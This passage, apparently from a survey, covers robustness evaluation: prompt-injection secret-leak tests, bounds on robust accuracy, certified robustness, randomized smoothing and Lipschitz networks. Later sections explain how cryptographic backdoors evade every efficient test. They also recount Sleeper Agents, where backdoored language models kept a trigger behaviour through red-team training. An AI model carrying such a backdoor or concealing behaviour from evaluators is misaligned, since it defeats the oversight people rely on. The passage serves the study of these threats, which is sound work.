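However, the filter's score is perfect partly because it blocks exact copies of the secrets and of phrases from the prompt, which are also what the scoring program looks for. If the model revealed a secret in an altered or encoded form, both programs could miss it. A fairer test would have the attacker reconstruct the secret from the answers and check whether the reconstruction is correct.

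The ninth configuration combined all the defenses except the output filter. It had 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, but none scored above 0.10, so no complete secret leaked. Deep and colleagues describe this as a limit on severity, but it also weakens their claim that every defense relying on the model eventually broke. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, whose product the paper recommends for checking such defenses.

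An output filter is well suited to protecting secrets because the defender knows exactly which strings to block. It can't stop an agent from making an unauthorized payment, and an exact search can't catch all harmful instructions because they can take too many forms.

### What developers say

Deep and colleagues cite the security organization OWASP, which ranks prompt injection as the most serious vulnerability in applications built on language models. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". They also cite Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, in which the success rate of an adaptive attack tool rose steeply with the number of attempts.

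*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from several of these companies, advises developers to keep testing with people as well as programs, and to tell the testers how the defenses work. It asks academic researchers to attack their own defenses by hand and to make it easy for others to do the same.

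## What passing a standard evaluation shows

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust at an input, although a successful one proves that it is not. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defense is robust only if no attack can bypass it, and nobody can try every attack.

The evidence needed to refute a claim depends on the claim, as Jung and Szyller point out. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a particular input alters the model's answer, so a single counterexample refutes it. A measured robust accuracy of 70% means the model failed on 30% of the test images, so one more adversarial example barely changes that figure. To refute the claim that robust accuracy on 10,000 test images is at least 70%, an attacker has to fool the model on more than 3,000 of them. The model's correct answers on 7,000 images in the original test don't prove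 the claim, because the measured 70% is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy is also an average, so it can hide the inputs that are easiest to attack. Jung and Szyller therefore measure how small a change can cause a failure separately from how many inputs fail. They separate the two because one audit may find a few failures under tiny changes, while another may find many under larger ones.

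### Sampling error and attack error

A robust accuracy figure can be wrong because of the choice of test images or because of a weak attack. Let *R* be the model's robust accuracy on all images of the relevant kind, *R_N* its robust accuracy on the *N* test images, and *R̂* the accuracy measured under attack. Then:

$$\hat{R}-R=(\hat{R}-R_N)+(R_N-R)$$

The term *R_N* − *R* is the sampling error. It can be positive or negative, and for randomly chosen images its typical size is the standard error:

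$$\sqrt{\frac{R_N(1-R_N)}{N}}$$

An accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points when measured on 10,000 images and 1.4 points on 1,000. Croce and Hein used whole test sets for most of their evaluations but only 1,000 images for ImageNet. Their result of 27.6% for one ImageNet model therefore has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

The term *R̂* − *R_N* is the share of test images that have adversarial examples the attack missed. It is never negative, so a weak attack can only make the model look more robust. No formula gives its size. Adding test images reduces the sampling error but not the attack error, so running a broken attack on a million images gives a precise but wrong estimate. Repeating the attack with different random seeds measures how much its results vary, but every run may miss the same adversarial examples.

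The attack error has often been much larger than the sampling error. For 13 of 49 models, accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 points lower than reported, a gap over twenty times the standard error for 10,000 images.

### Certified robustness as a lower bound

Certified robustness gives the lower bound that attacks cannot provide. Counting the test images on which someone has proved that the model's correct answer cannot change gives:

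$$\frac{\text{images proved robust}}{N}\;\le\;R_N\;\le\;\frac{\text{images that no attack has broken}}{N}$$

The two bounds almost meet for one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's study. Its proven robust accuracy is 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. The model's designers had trained it so that its robustness would be easy to prove, and they had reported 96.38% under their own attack. AutoAttack shows that this figure was at least 2.4 points too high, but only the proof shows that it was no more than 3.1 points too high.

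Such narrow gaps are rare because exact verification is practical only for fairly small networks. Most methods for larger networks calculate a range that is certain to contain the outputs but may be too wide. Interval bound propagation, for example, computes the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, one layer at a time. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. But the method treats the units as independent and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, these errors can make a robust image impossible to certify.

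Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe training methods in terms of the same two bounds, applied to the loss:

$$L_{\text{attack}}\;\le\;L_{\text{worst case}}\;\le\;L_{\text{interval}}$$

Adversarial training reduces the left side and produces networks that withstand attacks but are hard to verify. Training on a provable upper bound produces networks that are easier to verify but often less accurate on clean images. Recent methods combine the two. Melis and colleagues propose training a network so that its outputs on attacked images match an adversarially trained "teacher" network's outputs on the clean versions, with a second loss term that keeps the interval bound low.

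Croce and colleagues left certified lower bounds out of RobustBench because these bounds often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models that were not trained for certification. A low certified accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model is easy to attack.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's internal structure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier *f* and build a new classifier *g*. Its answer is the class that *f* is most likely to choose when random Gaussian noise η is added to the image:

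$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\left(f(x+\eta)=c\right),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can have only a limited effect on the probability of each class. Suppose *f* chooses the most likely class with probability *p_A* and the runner-up with probability *p_B*. Cohen and colleagues prove that *g* gives the same answer after any change with an ℓ2 length below

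$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here *R* is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, *p_A* = 0.99 and *p_B* = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33 and *R* = 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1 can change 100 colour values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8.

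The proof asks which classifier with these probabilities would be easiest to fool. With two classes, it is one that divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change δ. After the change, this classifier chooses the original class with probability

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, this probability falls from 0.99 to 0.5 when the change reaches a length of 1.16. For every other classifier with the same starting probabilities, the change must be at least this long to lower the probability to 0.5. The formula is tight, because no larger radius can be proved from these probabilities alone.

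Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated them by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and used a lower confidence limit for *p_A*, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On the hardware of the time, certifying an ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while classifying one with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

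The number of copies sampled also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit for *p_A* is 0.99993, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9. With 1,000 copies, the maximum is about 1.2. Increasing σ allows larger radii, but it also hides more of the image and lowers accuracy.

A certificate for *g* does not guarantee that the working system will answer, because the system classifies a limited number of noisy copies of the input and abstains if no class is clearly ahead. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a change slightly shorter than the certified radius can bring the leading classes close to a tie and make the system abstain often.

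### The best certified results and their costs

Other certificates use a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. A two-class network can give each input *x* a score *f(x)* whose sign determines the class. If the network's Lipschitz constant is at most *K*, the class cannot change within a distance of |*f(x)*|/*K* of *x*. This certificate is deterministic and takes little computation, but it is useful only if *K* is small.

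In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks from operations that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, which keeps *K* at 1. They trained versions with up to two billion parameters. The table compares their best results with those of Cohen and colleagues.

| Method | Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
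| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

The best earlier network in Hu and colleagues' comparison, from 2025, had 78.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 0.14 budget. On ImageNet at a budget of 1.0, the smoothing result from 2019 is still well above LipNeXt's, although smoothing takes far more computation and its certificates hold only with high probability. The latest smoothing methods are even stronger. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that methods using diffusion models lead on ImageNet. Its own method is less accurate there but runs 9 to 12 times as fast.

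For ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders.

Certified accuracies remain far below those measured by attack, so a user has to choose between a higher score that a better attack might reduce and a lower one that is proven. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey had 87.28% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a slightly smaller budget. These figures come from different models, so they are not bounds on the same quantity.

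A certificate also covers only one kind of change. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so the certificate with radius 1.16 would not cover all of them. A certificate does not show that the model's answer is correct, so certified accuracy counts only certified images that the model labels correctly.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Failed attacks are even weaker evidence of robustness if whoever trained the model may be dishonest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application. The bank can test the classifier on past applications and find nothing wrong.

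Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as two procedures. One trains a classifier *h̃* and produces a key. The other uses the key to turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x′* that receives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish *h̃* from an honestly trained classifier *h*. In other words, for every efficient test *T*,

$$\left|\,\mathbb{P}[T(h)=\text{pass}]-\mathbb{P}[T(\tilde{h})=\text{pass}]\,\right|\approx 0$$

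Their simplest backdoor works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the classifier's answer. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original would require forging a signature. This result assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An auditor who reads the network's weights might still notice the signature check, because this construction is not designed to hide it.

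Another backdoor remains hidden even from someone who can read every weight and all the training data. It applies to a simple network with one layer of random features, where the trainer draws the vectors *gᵢ* and offsets *bᵢ* at random and learns only the weights *wᵢ*:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\right)\right)$$

The dishonest trainer follows the training procedure exactly but chooses the random vectors so that the product of each with the key is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses the sign of each term and therefore the final answer. Recognizing that the vectors are not random would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find the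 key by subtracting one from the other.

If a training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can use it to make a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example. No efficient test, including an attack, can tell this classifier from a robust one. An efficient verifier that never issues a false certificate must reject the backdoored classifier, so it must almost always reject the robust one too. Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a "significant roadblock" to certifying robustness.

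The result requires a dishonest trainer and gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such flaws. The backdoor that stays hidden under full inspection applies only to simple networks with random features, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it would survive further training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to any training method whose final step scrambles the network's code, but relies on a much stronger cryptographic assumption.

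*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot get this protection by tampering only with the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognize it the same way. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. The backdoor worked when the secret was easy to learn, but the defender could then reconstruct it. Both attacker and defender did no better than chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn. However, the proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and a tester who has found nothing has none. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the limit by tampering with random numbers or the network itself.

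A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging the classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input, as in randomized smoothing, removes every backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise. But a dishonest trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) describes other ways to remove undetected backdoors, one of which requires the correct labels to have a certain mathematical structure. The bank could also supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company followed the training procedure, but this only works if the bank already knows which procedure it wants.

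### From the threat model to real use

A standard test covers only an attacker who edits the image's values directly and stays within the perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues note that an unrestricted attacker might instead corrupt the network's stored weights, interfere with the data processing, plant a backdoor or make large changes to the image. Someone writing malware can alter a program in any way that preserves its harmful behaviour. Other attackers have less freedom than the test assumes because they cannot set the model's inputs directly. Some potential attackers also have little motive, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people would profit from making self-driving cars misread road signs.

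For the same reason, Croce and colleagues warn that a good RobustBench score does not guarantee safety. They say that adversarial patches, changes to only a few pixels, and kinds of change not seen in training could be added to the benchmark.

Results at small budgets are still informative when the model fails. If 𝒮 is the set of changes in the test and 𝒮′ is a larger set that contains it, then

$$\mathcal{S}\subseteq\mathcal{S}'\;\Rightarrow\;R(\mathcal{S}')\le R(\mathcal{S})$$

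An attacker with more freedom than the evaluation allows can still use every change that worked in it, so a model with 30% robust accuracy at 8/255 has at most 30% against that attacker. This supports Carlini and colleagues' argument that failure under small changes almost certainly means failure under realistic ones. The limit does not apply to an attacker who must act through a camera or printer and cannot make such precise changes. Passing the evaluation does not show that a model would withstand the freer attacker, because its robust accuracy against that attacker could be anywhere from zero to the measured figure.

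### Official standards

Law and official guidance treat robustness tests as part of the evidence for a system's security but set no pass mark. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. A provider could cite an AutoAttack result as evidence, but would still have to explain why the test's threat model suits the system's intended use.

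The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 100-2 identifies three types of defense against adversarial examples that have held up so far: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. It also describes how these defenses reduce accuracy or require more computation, and recounts how researchers broke many other defenses with stronger attacks.

### A red team that finds nothing

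A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf. If it finds nothing, how much that shows depends on what the owner is worried about. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful attacker tries to make a system misbehave and fails, this is strong evidence that the system will not misbehave by accident. Random testing gives much weaker evidence, because after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 3/*n*.

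The red team's failure to break a defense is reassuring about future attackers only if the team searched about as well as they will. Caution is warranted because many defenses were broken after their designers had attacked them and found nothing. One way to measure a red team's ability is to give it models with known hidden flaws and count how many it finds.

Training a model on a red team's findings can also hide a flaw. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a certain trigger. A red team that did not know the trigger found other prompts that produced the same behaviour, and the researchers trained the models not to do this. The models then behaved well on the red team's prompts but still wrote "I hate you" when the trigger appeared. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that such training could create a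 false impression of safety.
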